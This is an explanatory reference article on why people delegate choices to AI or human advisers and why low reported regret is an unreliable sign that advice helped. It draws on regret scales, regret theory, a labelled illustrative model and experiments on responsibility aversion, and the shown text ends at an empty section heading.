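# Delegating decisions to AI to avoid responsibility and regret

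## What regret is and why it is used to judge decisions

Regret is the painful thought that a different choice would have left one better off. Psychologists and medical researchers often ask people how much they regret a decision, and they take low regret as a sign that the decision served the person well. This inference is less reliable when the person did not make the choice alone. Suppose a woman has job offers from a large insurer and a small engineering firm. She describes both to a chatbot and takes the job it recommends, at the small firm. A year later, a researcher asks whether she regrets it, and she says she does not.

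Perhaps the chatbot gave her good advice, and without it she would have picked the insurer, which would have suited her less than the small firm does. But the small firm may be no better than the insurer, or somewhat worse, and she may feel little regret because the choice never seemed to be hers. Both explanations can be partly true, and we can't tell from her answer how much each contributes.

Regret requires a comparison with the forgone option, the one not taken, which here is the job at the insurer. The person may or may not learn how that option would have turned out. Economists build the same comparison into formal models of choice. Disappointment is the painful thought that things turned out worse than hoped, whoever or whatever caused it. *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) explains the standard view that a disappointed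 person compares the outcome with what she expected from the same option. If the engineering firm loses its main client and cancels the woman's project, she can be disappointed without thinking about the insurer. She can also feel regret without disappointment, for instance if the job goes just as she hoped and she then hears that the insurer has doubled its salaries.

Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel later about a choice they have yet to make. The neuroscientist Chris Frith argues in *The psychology of volition* (2013) that anticipating regret changes what people do. It may be why the woman opened the chatbot. Someone who can already picture herself wishing she had gone to the insurer has a motive to bring in another party.

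Whether bringing in another party works depends on felt responsibility, which is how far a person sees an outcome as their own doing. Frith's review gives some reason to think that this feeling can be mistaken. In experiments by Haggard and colleagues, people who pressed a button and heard a tone a quarter of a second later judged the two events to be closer together than they were. When magnetic stimulation of the brain produced the movement instead, people judged the events to be further apart. Frith concludes that the brain infers the sense of having caused something, and can infer it wrongly. Career decisions are very different from button presses, but the woman who signed her own contract could still feel anything from full responsibility to almost none.

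Blame is responsibility that other people assign for a bad outcome, sometimes with punishment. The woman's husband may blame her for a job that she attributes to the chatbot. Onlookers may also assign someone less responsibility without punishing them less. In the experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed selfish advice. They shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (a difference of about two points, with a standard deviation over 25), but they punished people who followed human advice no less than those who followed AI advice. Responsibility shifting is a fall in felt responsibility or in blame because another party chose or advised.

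Help, finally, means improving how well the chosen option serves the person, apart from how they feel about having chosen it. The chatbot helped the woman if the engineering job gives her more of what she wants from work than the job she would otherwise have taken. Any relief she got from not having to make the decision alone may also be worth something, but it has to be counted separately.

### Delegation and advice-taking

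Delegating means letting another person or a machine make the choice, while taking advice means hearing a recommendation and choosing to follow it. The woman took advice. She would have delegated if she had connected an AI agent to her email account and told it to accept whichever offer it rated higher. Chatbot users usually take advice too, since they read the recommendation and then act on it themselves.

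People are much more willing to consult an AI adviser than to let it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers, each tailored to the participant's own values, and asked which, if any, they would use in various new tasks. Participants turned down all three in 12% of choices when the task was only to consult an adviser, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so these percentages are a rough guide at best. In an earlier part of the study, participants were asked whom they would go to for advice on a dilemma. They most often (40% of the time) picked the adviser that argued from their values but recommended against the option those values favored, which suggests they had little wish to have the matter settled for them.

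Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can edit files and send messages. In one task the agent compared three internship offers and recommended one. In another it wrote and sent an email to a professor. The students were content to give the agent wide latitude when it only advised them. For the email, their trust fell to 3.10 on a five-point scale, and their wish to approve the action first rose to 4.65. The researchers define "delegation regret" as the dissatisfaction people feel when an agent does something they would not have authorized, even if it does it well. This differs from regret as defined above, because a student may think the email was fine, be no worse off for it, and still object that the agent sent it without asking.

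The distinction matters because much of the research on regret and responsibility concerns choices that another party made outright. If an agent had accepted the job for her, the woman could truthfully say that she did not choose it. She cannot quite say that after taking a chatbot's advice, because she was free to ignore it. She may even have more to regret. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, suggest that following bad advice may draw a person's attention to the decision to trust the adviser, which was her own. So a finding that people feel less regret when a computer picks for them may not apply to people who follow a chatbot's advice. But someone who accepts a recommendation without weighing it has the final say in little more than name, and may feel about as responsible as someone who delegated.

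### How researchers measure regret

Researchers mostly measure regret with improvised, unvalidated questions, according to *The Regret Elements Scale* (Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues, 2016). The simplest method is a single rating. *Thinking Styles and Regret in Physicians* had doctors rate their regret from 1 to 6, and defended the method by arguing that such questions are quick and easy to understand, and that any instrument will reliably detect regret.

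The last of these claims looks too generous. Marcatto and Ferrante (2008), in *The Regret and Disappointment Scale*, tested it with a vignette experiment, in which people read about a situation and say how they would feel or act. Italian students read that they had missed an important work meeting, either because of their own decision or because of events they could not control. Some of them then answered one direct question, about either regret or disappointment. Their ratings did not differ reliably between the two stories. Even when the cause was beyond their control, students asked about regret gave an average rating of 5.14 out of 7, and students asked about disappointment gave 4.54. Marcatto and Ferrante point to similar confusion in earlier work by other researchers, so the Italian wording may not be the cause. When the woman tells a researcher she has no regret, then, she may mean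 only that nothing bad has happened.

Their own scale avoids the words "regret" and "disappointment". People rate their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 7. The Regret Index averages the ratings for "I wish I had made a different choice" and "I feel responsible for what happened to me". The Disappointment Index averages the ratings for "I wish the events that were beyond my control had happened differently" and a statement that such events caused what happened. Three further items ask how sorry the person is, how satisfied they are, and whether a different choice or different events would have made things go better.

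The new scale did distinguish the two stories. The Regret Index averaged 5.39 when the reader's own decision had caused the missed meeting and 2.90 when outside events had. In another vignette, about a losing gamble, it averaged 4.15 among readers who learned that the gamble they had passed up would have won, and 2.25 among readers who learned nothing about it. Likewise, the woman in the job case will probably report less regret if she never finds out how things would have gone at the insurer, no matter who made the choice.

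Half of the Regret Index, however, is a question about responsibility. Suppose the engineering job turns out badly and the woman rates her wish for a different choice at 5. If she feels entirely responsible, she answers 7 to the other item and her index is 6. If she feels that the chatbot really chose, she answers 1 and her index is 3. The job is just as bad and her wish just as strong, so the index is lower only because it includes responsibility. And if she thinks of the recommendation as an event beyond her control, some of her unhappiness will be counted in the Disappointment Index instead.

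Marcatto and Ferrante included the responsibility item because it is part of the definition of regret they adopted, though psychologists dispute whether regret requires responsibility. The design is sensible for telling regret from bad luck but poor for finding out whether advice helped. Some evidence also suggests that the wish and responsibility items do not always belong in one index. When Stachowicz and Idzikowska used the scale to study reactions to AI and human advice, internal consistency (a statistic that approaches 1 when items rise and fall together) was between 0.26 and 0.51 for the two indices, compared with 0.64 for the Regret Index in the original study. It would be safer to report the wish and the responsibility separately when consistency is that low.

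The ten-item scale of Buchanan and colleagues makes part of that separation possible. Five items concern thoughts, such as "I would have been better off had I decided differently", which is nearly the definition of regret given above. The other five concern feelings, and two of these are explicitly about self-blame. A researcher could remove self-blame from the wording by dropping the feelings items, but the answers would still be related to responsibility. In the group's second study, people who held themselves more responsible for what had happened also scored higher on the thoughts items, with a correlation of 0.49. How responsible they held other people was almost unrelated to those scores.

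Medicine has its own standard measure of regret, the Decision Regret Scale. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, which distributes it, describes it on its *Decision Regret Scale* page as a measure of "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision. Respondents rate how far they agree with five statements: that the decision was right, that it was wise, that they would make the same choice again, that they regret the choice, and that it did them a lot of harm. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2022) gives the scoring method, which is to reverse the scores for the two negative statements, average all five, subtract 1 and multiply by 25. Scores range from 0 (no regret) to 100.

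A woman who mildly agrees with each favorable statement and mildly disagrees with each unfavorable one scores 25. According to *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, any score above 25 indicates high regret. Changing just one of her answers to neutral would raise her score to 30, so someone labeled as having "high regret" can be fairly content.

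None of the five statements mentions who was responsible, and "the choice that was made" leaves open who made it. Feeling less responsible therefore cannot lower this score through the wording alone, as it can with the Regret Index. It could still lower the score indirectly, if people who feel that someone else chose are less inclined to say "I regret". *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, a study of people who decided on behalf of intensive-care patients, points out a different limitation, that the scale concentrates on the option and the outcome and has little to do with how the person reached the decision. The woman could therefore get a good score because of a lucky outcome.

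### Why low regret counts as a good sign

A researcher cannot directly measure whether the chatbot helped the woman, because nobody can observe the year she would have had if she hadn't spent it at the engineering firm. A controlled trial can estimate the average difference across many people, but it is expensive and slow. Asking people about regret takes a few minutes. PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, an entry in a public collection of research measures, lists the Decision Regret Scale as free to use and notes that people can fill it in themselves, without a trained interviewer.

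The question is also asked after the outcome. PhenX Toolkit advises waiting until the respondent can reflect on the effects of the decision. If the chatbot's designer asks for a rating at the end of the conversation, the woman can only say how convincing the recommendation sounded. A year later, she knows what the commute and her manager are like. This is an advantage, but the score then depends on when she is asked. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* mentions other studies in which regret grew over time. Asking about regret can also cause it, as happened to a patient in the breast cancer surgery research described in *Unexpected outcomes of measuring decision regret* (2022).

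The best argument for using regret to judge decisions is probably that it relies on the person's own standards. There is no correct answer to which of two jobs is better, because one applicant cares about salary and another about being home by five. An outsider grading their choices would have to impose a ranking of these priorities, whereas someone who says whether she regrets a choice applies her own. Diotaiuti and colleagues accordingly propose using the Decision Regret Scale beyond medicine, in career guidance, marketing studies and relationship choices.

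Their evidence is narrower than the proposal. They gave the scale to 2,534 Italian university students, who imagined everyday choices such as watching a film or cleaning the house. The five items formed a coherent measure, but that does not show that people with low scores had chosen well. One result suggests otherwise. Students who favored deciding rationally, after careful consideration, reported more regret, while those who tended to put decisions off or make them impulsively reported less. Careful people may choose no worse but judge their choices more strictly. Two people could then take the same job on the same advice, do equally well in it, and report different levels of regret.

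## How regret can fall without the decision getting better

In the standard economic theory of regret, it makes no difference who made the choice. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1982) begins with evidence that people facing uncertain sums of money do not always choose the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much each possible outcome is worth to them. The usual explanation was that the calculation is too hard. Bell thought some people also accept less money to avoid regret. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory the same year, called "regret theory".

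The theory adds a term to the value of an option:

experienced value = v(chosen) + R(v(chosen) − v(forgone))

Here v is the worth of an outcome on its own. R is zero when the two options turn out equally well, negative when the forgone option turns out better (regret), and positive when it turns out worse (which economists call rejoicing).

Suppose the job at the insurer is certain to be worth 6 points to the woman. The job at the engineering firm is worth 7 if the firm keeps its main client and 0 if it loses the client, and the chance of keeping it is 90%. The engineering job is worth 6.3 on average, so she should take it if regret is no concern. Now suppose that regret subtracts one sixth of the square of the shortfall between her job and the one she turned down, and ignore rejoicing. If she joins the firm and it loses the client, she is 6 points behind and regret subtracts another 6, which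 lowers the average for this choice to 5.7. If she joins the insurer and the firm keeps the client, she is only 1 point behind and regret subtracts a sixth of a point, which lowers the average to 5.85. She therefore joins the insurer, and gives up 0.3 points of average value to avoid a small chance of a large regret. If regret grew only in proportion to the shortfall, she would prefer the engineering firm however intensely she felt regret.

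Under this theory, a chatbot can reduce the woman's regret by changing which job she takes or what she finds out about the other one. The mere fact that it recommended the job has no effect.

### Self-blame and justification

In *Regret in decision making* (2002), Connolly and Zeelenberg proposed decision justification theory, which divides regret into two parts. One comes from comparing the outcome with something better, and the other is self-blame for having chosen badly. Self-blame depends on whether the person thinks she had adequate reasons for her choice, so the recommendation itself can matter. If the engineering job goes wrong, the woman can be sorry that she isn't at the insurer and still think she decided sensibly.

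In *The Effects of Action, Normality, and Decision Carefulness on Anticipated Regret*, Reb and Connolly (2007) tested this with a vignette about a mother deciding whether to vaccinate her child against flu. Whatever she decides, the child is ill for almost three weeks, either from the flu or from the vaccine's side effects. Some of the 180 American students read that she had talked to several doctors, read medical journals, consulted family and friends, and thought seriously about it. Others read that she had done none of this. The students rated how much regret they would feel in her place on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 5.64 for the careful decision, 7.67 for the careless one, and 7.56 when students had no information about how she decided.

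The vignette described the flu and the side effects as about equally likely and severe. The careful mother's research therefore could not have led her to a much better choice, but students still expected two points less regret in her case. In Singapore, the difference was about half as large (7.03 against 8.08). The students were guessing how they would feel, and real parents of sick children might react differently. The careful mother also did several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the reduction came from asking doctors.

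There are other reasons to think that a respected adviser would reduce self-blame. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, describe research in which consumers who thought about possible regret before choosing leaned more toward well-known brands. They also cite an argument that an investor who loses money on an unconventional company blames herself, but treats a fall in IBM's share price as an act of God. The loss may be the same size in both cases. Like IBM's name, a recommendation from a trusted source could give the woman a reasonable justification for her choice.

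It is less clear that a chatbot has this kind of standing. In *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025), people in Britain imagined being a new consultant whose report had disappointed a client. They reported more regret on average if the consultant had used an AI tool instead of asking a senior analyst, though the difference was smaller when AI was the usual choice at the firm. Nobody in the vignette worked without help, so we can't tell from this experiment whether using AI leads to more or less regret than deciding alone. But it suggests that advice from a machine can be a weaker excuse than advice from a colleague.

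Whether a decision feels justified depends on the chooser's own standards. Reb and Connolly give the example of a mother who decides against vaccination because of a dream or a fortune-teller's advice. She may feel entirely justified, even if she would give skeptics different reasons. Her self-blame therefore depends on how much she trusts the fortune-teller, regardless of how accurate the fortune-teller is.

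An adviser's confidence may matter for a similar reason. In *The impact of doubt on the experience of regret*, Van de Calseyde, Zeelenberg and Evers (2018) found across six sets of studies that people who doubted a decision after making it, but before learning the outcome, regretted a bad outcome more because they blamed themselves more. The paper had considered that doubters might blame themselves for choosing wrongly despite a warning, but also that they might feel less regret because a bad outcome would surprise them less. If a chatbot's assured tone keeps the woman from having second thoughts, it should therefore reduce her regret over a bad outcome, and a chatbot can sound just as assured when its advice is poor. The tone would have to prevent doubts after she accepts the job, because doubts before the decision had no detectable effect on regret.

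### An illustrative model

The two theories can be combined in a simple formula. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and no one has fitted it to data:

regret = r × max(0, value of forgone option − value of chosen option)

Felt responsibility, r, is 1 if the person sees the choice as entirely her own and 0 if she does not see it as hers at all. The "max" means she feels no regret when the option she took was at least as good as the other.

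In a hypothetical example, a large number of users each choose between an option worth 10 and an option worth 4, and later learn what both were worth. On their own, 40% take the worse option. Each of them has a regret of 6 and the rest have none, so mean regret is 2.4, and the mean value of the chosen options is 7.6. The users could instead have one of three advisers.

| | Take the worse option | Felt responsibility (r) | Mean value | Mean regret |
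|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 40% | 1 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Helpful adviser | 20% | 1 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Useless adviser | 40% | 1/2 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Harmful adviser | 60% | 1/3 | 6.4 | 1.2 |

All three advisers cut mean regret in half. The helpful adviser prevents half of the mistakes. The useless one prevents none, but its users feel half as responsible for their mistakes. Users of the harmful adviser make more mistakes than they would have made alone, but they feel so little responsibility that their mean regret is still only 1.2.

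In this model, mean regret is r times the share of users who take the worse option, times 6. A researcher who finds a mean of 1.2 can infer only that r times that share is 0.2. The share could be anything from 20% to 100%, because an adviser that always recommended the worse option would produce the same mean if r fell to 1/5. The harmful adviser brings regret below the level of people who chose alone whenever r is less than 2/3, so bad advice can look good without an extreme shift in responsibility. But r could also rise. Neuroscience News reports a Cornell University study in which people who followed bad advice against their own judgment blamed themselves more.

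The formula probably overstates the effect of responsibility, because regret falls to zero when r is 0. Zeelenberg and Pieters would accept this, since they hold that people do not feel regret about outcomes they had no part in causing. But Matarazzo and colleagues ran two vignette experiments, each with 336 participants, about a woman making an important career decision. When circumstances forced her to give up the option she wanted, participants attributed high regret to her even if things turned out well. The ratings did not depend on how responsible she was or how justifiable the decision was. Being forced to give up a job is quite different from accepting a chatbot's suggestion, but someone who takes the engineering job against her own inclination, because the chatbot recommended it so confidently, may also go on missing the job she wanted.

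Decision justification theory suggests a milder version of the formula, in which only part of regret depends on responsibility. Suppose half of it does, and the other half depends only on the outcome. The useless adviser can then bring mean regret down to 1.2 only if its users feel no responsibility. With the harmful adviser, mean regret can't fall below 1.8, but that is still less than the 2.4 of people who chose alone, so the adviser could look mildly helpful. How much a regret score can mislead therefore depends on how much of regret is self-blame.

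### Telling the advisers apart

In the original version of the model, several other measurements separate the three advisers that mean regret cannot.

| | Regret among those who did badly | Mean disappointment | Pride among those who did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Helpful adviser | 6 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Useless adviser | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Harmful adviser | 2 | 3.6 | 2 |

The most direct approach is to count how often users take the worse option (20%, 40% or 60%) and compare that with the 40% rate among people who choose alone. This works well for decisions with a correct answer, such as a diagnosis that a later test confirms, but badly for choices like the woman's, which have none. Researchers often rely on regret to judge choices of this second kind.

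Comparing only people who did badly removes the effect of the adviser's accuracy. They all ended up 6 points behind, so any difference in their regret comes from r. Zeelenberg, van der Pligt and de Vries (2000) made a comparison of this kind in *Attributions of responsibility and affective reactions to decision outcomes*. They asked 80 Dutch students about two employees who spent a company outing at a rain-soaked amusement park while their colleagues enjoyed a science museum. Robert had chosen the park, and Jerome had been put in that group without knowing there was a choice. Asked who felt worse, 64% of the students said Robert and 36% said Jerome. They had to name one of the two, so these percentages don't measure how much worse they thought he felt.

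This test can mislead if advisers change how bad the remaining mistakes are. For example, a chatbot might talk people out of disastrous jobs but let them take slightly inferior ones. Its users who did badly might be only 3 points behind instead of 6, and would report a regret of 3 while feeling fully responsible. The chatbot would then look the same as the useless adviser on this test. Researchers therefore need to compare people whose losses were about the same size.

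Who made the choice should affect disappointment less than regret, because disappointment depends on how the outcome compares with what the person hoped for. If every user in the model hoped for the option worth 10, those who got the worse option fell 6 points short. Mean disappointment is then 1.2 with the helpful adviser, 2.4 with the useless one and 3.6 with the harmful one. Low regret with undiminished disappointment would be a warning sign that decisions had not improved. But a chatbot could also change disappointment by changing the woman's hopes, increasing it by overselling the engineering firm or reducing it by lowering her expectations, even if the choice itself stayed just as good.

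A fall in responsibility should also reduce pride. If the woman thinks that the chatbot chose the job, she has less reason to congratulate herself when it goes well. If pride is the mirror image of regret, its value is 6 for successful users of the helpful adviser, 3 for those of the useless one and 2 for those of the harmful one. In a second experiment by Zeelenberg and colleagues, 40 students read about people who got the same good or bad result either by acting or by deciding not to act. One vignette compared someone who picked a lottery ticket with someone who received one. On a scale from −5 to 5, students expected the person who picked to feel better after winning (4.05 against 3.60) and worse after missing the prize (−1.63 against −1.22), though picking a ticket doesn't improve the odds. The experiment measured general good or bad feelings rather than pride and involved no adviser,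 so it supports the prediction about pride only indirectly.

The test may miss some cases because, as the same paper notes, people tend to credit themselves for good outcomes and blame outside causes for bad ones. A user could think "I was smart to ask" when the job goes well and "the chatbot misled me" when it goes badly. She would then feel less regret but no less pride. So reduced pride is fairly good evidence that responsibility has shifted, but undiminished pride is weak evidence that it hasn't.

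### Missing information and changed standards

So far, everyone in the model has learned what both options were worth. Real people often don't learn this, and van de Calseyde and colleagues cite many studies in which people felt the most regret when they did. Suppose half of the users who chose alone never hear about the option they passed up, and these users feel no regret. Mean regret among all who chose alone then falls from 2.4 to 1.2, although they made just as many mistakes and feel just as responsible. A chatbot could have this effect by steering people toward choices whose alternatives they will never hear about again.

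This is easy to confuse with responsibility shifting unless a researcher asks what people know, because average regret among those who did badly would be 3, the same as with the useless adviser. Pride would also fall by half if users who don't know that the other option was worse feel no pride.

Not knowing what the rejected option would have brought may also increase regret. Sanchez (2022), in *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret*, reports research in which people could feel less regret after seeing the forgone alternative than when left uncertain about it. One possible explanation is that people imagine the alternative as better than it was. Zeelenberg and Pieters describe a study in which merely choosing made the rejected option more appealing. If the woman imagines that the insurer would have been worth 12 to her, but it would have been worth 10, learning the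 truth reduces her regret from 8 to 6. Missing information can therefore raise or lower a regret score, depending on what people imagine in its place.

Advice can also change what a person wants from a decision. Suppose that before the conversation the woman cared mainly about salary and free evenings, and that by those standards the insurer is worth 10 and the engineering firm 4. The chatbot talks at length about independence and learning new skills, and she takes the engineering job. A year later, she judges the jobs by the chatbot's standards and values the engineering job at 10 and the insurer at 4. She now feels no regret or disappointment, even if she feels fully responsible, and she is proud of her choice. The chatbot looks like the helpful adviser on every measure that relies on her present feelings.

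A researcher could detect the change by recording the user's priorities before the conversation and later checking how well the job meets them. It would still be hard to tell whether the chatbot had helped. The user may have discovered that she never cared much about salary, in which case her later judgment is the better guide. Or she may have picked up a way of describing her situation that makes her current job look good. The model can't distinguish these cases because it takes the values of the options as given.

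### Who asks for advice

When people choose for themselves whether to delegate or ask for advice, those who do are also unlikely to be a random sample. According to Zeelenberg and Pieters, people anticipate regret when a decision is difficult and important and when they expect to learn soon how both options turned out. Some people are also more prone to regret than others. If anticipated regret leads people to consult a chatbot, its users will tend to be people prone to regret who face hard decisions, and they might well report more regret than other people even if the advice is good.

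For example, suppose that people with easy decisions decide alone and take the worse option 20% of the time. People with hard decisions would take it 60% of the time alone, but they consult a chatbot, which reduces the figure to 40%. With full responsibility and the same values as before, mean regret is 2.4 for the chatbot's users and 1.2 for the people who decided alone. The chatbot has reduced its users' mean regret by a third, from 3.6 to 2.4, but comparing the two groups would suggest that asking for advice doubles regret.

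The bias can also run the other way. People who never feel very responsible for their decisions may be the most willing to delegate them. If their r is 1/2 and they take the worse option 40% of the time, with or without an adviser, their mean regret is 1.2. If people who insist on choosing for themselves have an r of 1 and take the worse option just as often, their mean regret is 2.4. The adviser has had no effect on anyone, but a researcher comparing the two groups could easily conclude that it halved regret.

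Comparing users who followed the advice with users who rejected it doesn't solve the problem, because people may be readier to follow a recommendation they already agreed with, and those who reject one may have unusual circumstances that the chatbot didn't know about. A better method is to give a randomly selected half of the participants access to the chatbot, then compare everyone who had access, including those who ignored the advice, with everyone who didn't.

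Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't explain why their regret later differs. In a trial of any of the three advisers in the model, mean regret would show the same fall, from 2.4 to 1.2, so researchers would still have to measure choices, disappointment and pride to explain the fall. Even in a trial, the people who did badly may not be comparable across groups, because a good adviser prevents some kinds of mistake more than others.

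A trial may also change how responsible people feel. The woman chose to consult the chatbot, so if its advice turns out badly, she can blame herself for trusting it, as Stachowicz and Idzikowska suggest. Someone who gets an adviser from a researcher has less reason for self-blame, and may therefore report less regret than someone who sought out the same advice.

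## Experiments on why people hand choices to others

People may delegate a choice because the other party knows more, or because they don't want a bad outcome to be their fault. Researchers can look for these motives by changing one feature of a choice and seeing who delegates it.

Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions*, report eight such experiments on people choosing for themselves. They began with a pilot study to check whether people expect delegation to reduce their responsibility. In the pilot, 196 people ranked 14 ice cream flavors, then imagined that a shop had only their fourth and fifth favorites left and that they disliked the one they got. They rated how responsible they would feel at 5.91 on a scale from 1 to 7 if they had picked the flavor themselves, and at 4.52 if they had let Jenny, the server, pick it. Jenny's responsibility rose from 1.69 to 3.27, so the total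 hardly changed. People expected some responsibility to move to Jenny, but they still held themselves more responsible than her for a flavor she had picked.

This shift is smaller than those in the model above. If 5.91 corresponds to full responsibility (r = 1) and the bottom of the scale to none, then 4.52 corresponds to an r of about 0.72. That is enough to make the useless adviser look helpful, but not the harmful one. Rating scales are too crude for this calculation to provide strong evidence, and findings about choosing ice cream may not apply to choosing careers.

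### Difficult choices

If people delegate to avoid regret, they should do so more often when a choice is difficult, because they have more reason to fear that the other option is better. Steffel and Williams tested this with 366 students in San Diego, who each got a free pair of earphones. In some sessions the students chose between silver earbuds and black over-the-head headphones, which is a fairly easy choice. In others they chose between silver earbuds and grey ones. In either case, they could instead ask for whichever pair the experimenter thought best. When the choice was easy, 11% did this, compared with 28% when it was difficult.

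But a student who sees little difference between silver and grey may delegate because she doesn't care which she gets. Indifference is a less plausible explanation in another experiment, in which 296 students imagined that they had injured their necks in a car accident. They could have surgery and perhaps live with constant pain, or refuse it and risk paralysis. When the doctor described the options in plain language, 20% of the students left the decision to the doctor, compared with 38% when the doctor used medical jargon.

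Jargon may also remind patients how much more the doctor knows, and it may leave them unsure what they are choosing between. Of the students who read the jargon version, 41% later answered three questions about the case correctly, compared with 72% of those who read the plain version. Poor understanding probably doesn't fully explain why students delegated, because even among those who answered all three questions correctly, 38% delegated after reading the jargon version, compared with 14% after the plain one.

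Steffel and Williams tested the role of expertise more directly by asking 403 adults to imagine renting a foreign film. A friend, who would not be watching with them, offered to help them pick. Some participants read that the friend had seen both available films, and others that the friend had seen neither.

| | Easy choice | Difficult choice |
|---|---|---|
| Friend had seen neither film | 30% delegated | 54% delegated |
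| Friend had seen both films | 57% delegated | 79% delegated |

Difficulty increased delegation by about the same amount in both rows. This would be surprising if people with difficult choices mainly wanted better information, because a friend who has seen neither film has little to offer. Still, expertise mattered at least as much as difficulty. Overall, 68% of participants delegated to the friend who had seen the films and 42% to the friend who had not. Participants in a separate test did not consider the second friend completely ignorant. They rated that friend's relevant expertise at 3.75 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the first, perhaps because they assumed that a friend knows their taste.

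In this experiment, delegating meant asking the friend which film to rent and then renting that one. This resembles following a chatbot's recommendation more than the earphone experiment did, except that participants committed to following the advice before hearing it.

### Regret or disappointment

People might also delegate difficult choices because they fear a bad outcome, whoever causes it. To separate this fear from regret, Steffel and Williams ran another ice cream experiment with 823 new participants. Again only two flavors were available, but this time the researchers varied both how close the two were in the participant's ranking and whether the participant liked them. People who want to avoid disappointment should let Jenny choose when both flavors are unappealing, while those who want to avoid regret should let her choose when the flavors are close, since they could easily wish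 they had picked the other one.

Participants rated their preference from 1 (choose for myself) to 7 (let Jenny choose). The average was 3.76 when the flavors were close and 3.37 when they were far apart. Whether the flavors were appealing made no reliable difference (3.50 for appealing pairs and 3.64 for unappealing ones). This counts against disappointment as the main motive, but the effect of closeness was small, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in answers. That effect also nearly disappeared for unappealing pairs, although people can presumably also regret picking the worse of two bad flavors.

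The participants then imagined having to choose alone and disliking what they got. They rated four statements about regret, such as wanting to kick themselves, and four about disappointment, such as feeling powerless to get a good flavor. Anticipated regret directly predicted the wish to delegate, while anticipated disappointment predicted it only indirectly, through regret. Steffel and Williams conclude that people delegate to avoid responsibility for a poor choice, and that the wish to avoid a poor outcome does not fully explain delegation.

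This conclusion relies on mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the chain runs from close flavors to a feeling of difficulty, then to anticipated regret, and finally to delegation. The researchers controlled only which flavors people saw, not how much regret they anticipated. Someone who is generally unsure of her own taste may both expect to regret her choice and want Jenny's help, even if neither causes the other. Participants also answered the questions about regret after saying whether they wanted Jenny to choose, so those who had just asked for help may have described choosing alone as unpleasant to justify asking.

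Even if the analysis is right about causes, regret explains only a small part of the effect. The path through difficulty and regret accounted for between 0.003 and 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, and another path that also included disappointment accounted for between 0.001 and 0.03. The upper ends of these ranges add up to 0.07 points, less than a fifth of the 0.39-point difference between close and distant flavors. The path through difficulty alone accounted for between 0.18 and 0.41 points. So people turned to Jenny mostly because of something that the questions about regret did not capture. It could have been the effort of deciding or uncertainty, or the questions may have measured regret badly.

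A stronger experiment would vary anticipated regret itself. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that they will also get a spoonful of the flavor they don't take. This should increase anticipated regret without making the flavors harder to choose between. If this half delegated more, that would be much better evidence that people delegate to avoid regret.

### Choosing for other people

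When a choice affects someone else, the person choosing also has to worry about blame. *With great power, comes great responsibility* (Steffel, 2016) describes experiments by Steffel, Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham in which people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for someone else as one for themselves.

Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes two of these experiments, in which participants imagined booking a hotel for a business trip. They were more willing to leave the booking to an office manager when it was for their boss than when it was for themselves, especially if the only options were two-star hotels. The second experiment varied whether the boss would know who had made the choice. Participants delegated more when the boss would know, which suggests they wanted to avoid blame. But even when the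 boss would never find out, they delegated more than for their own trips. Steffel thinks the prospect of feeling responsible for another person's bad outcome is enough to make people delegate.

The group's other results make it less likely that participants delegated mainly because they thought the office manager knew more about the boss's taste in hotels. According to Steffel, when all the options were unappealing, people were willing to delegate even to a coworker with no relevant expertise, and cared more about whether the other person could take responsibility. According to the World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016), participants delegated only to people of equal or higher status who would be officially responsible for the outcome. They avoided delegating to subordinates, whoever was officially responsible, because they expected to be blamed anyway.

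Choosing for someone else did not make people more inclined to postpone the decision or flip a coin, either. A coin would have spared them the trouble of choosing as well as an office manager would, so the difference seems to be that nobody can hold a coin responsible.

Responsibility for others may also lead people to delegate by making them doubt themselves. Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, had people in Zurich judge which of two circles contained more dots. In some rounds the answer affected only the participant's own pay, and in others it affected the pay of a group of four. Participants were equally accurate in both cases but less confident when deciding for the group, even when the researchers told them after every round whether they were right. Quadrupling the stakes without involving other people did not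 reduce confidence, so the larger sum at stake probably does not explain the effect.

In one version of the task, participants could pass the decision to a panel of experts whose accuracy they knew. When the experts were right 90% of the time, participants delegated more often when deciding for the group than for themselves, though probably by a few percentage points at most. There was no detectable difference when the experts were right 70% of the time. Bao and colleagues call the tendency "responsibility aversion", and their simulations suggest that the fall in confidence is enough to explain it.

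If they are right, these participants delegated because they trusted themselves less, and not simply to escape blame. Passing a question to someone who is right 90% of the time is a sensible response to doubt, even when the doubt is unjustified. But the participants also had a reason to worry about blame, because at the end the experimenter announced in front of the group how accurate its members had been, leaving out the decisions they had delegated. Decisions passed to the 70% panel were left out too, so a wish to protect one's reputation doesn't explain why only the better panel attracted more delegation.

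### Punishment after delegation

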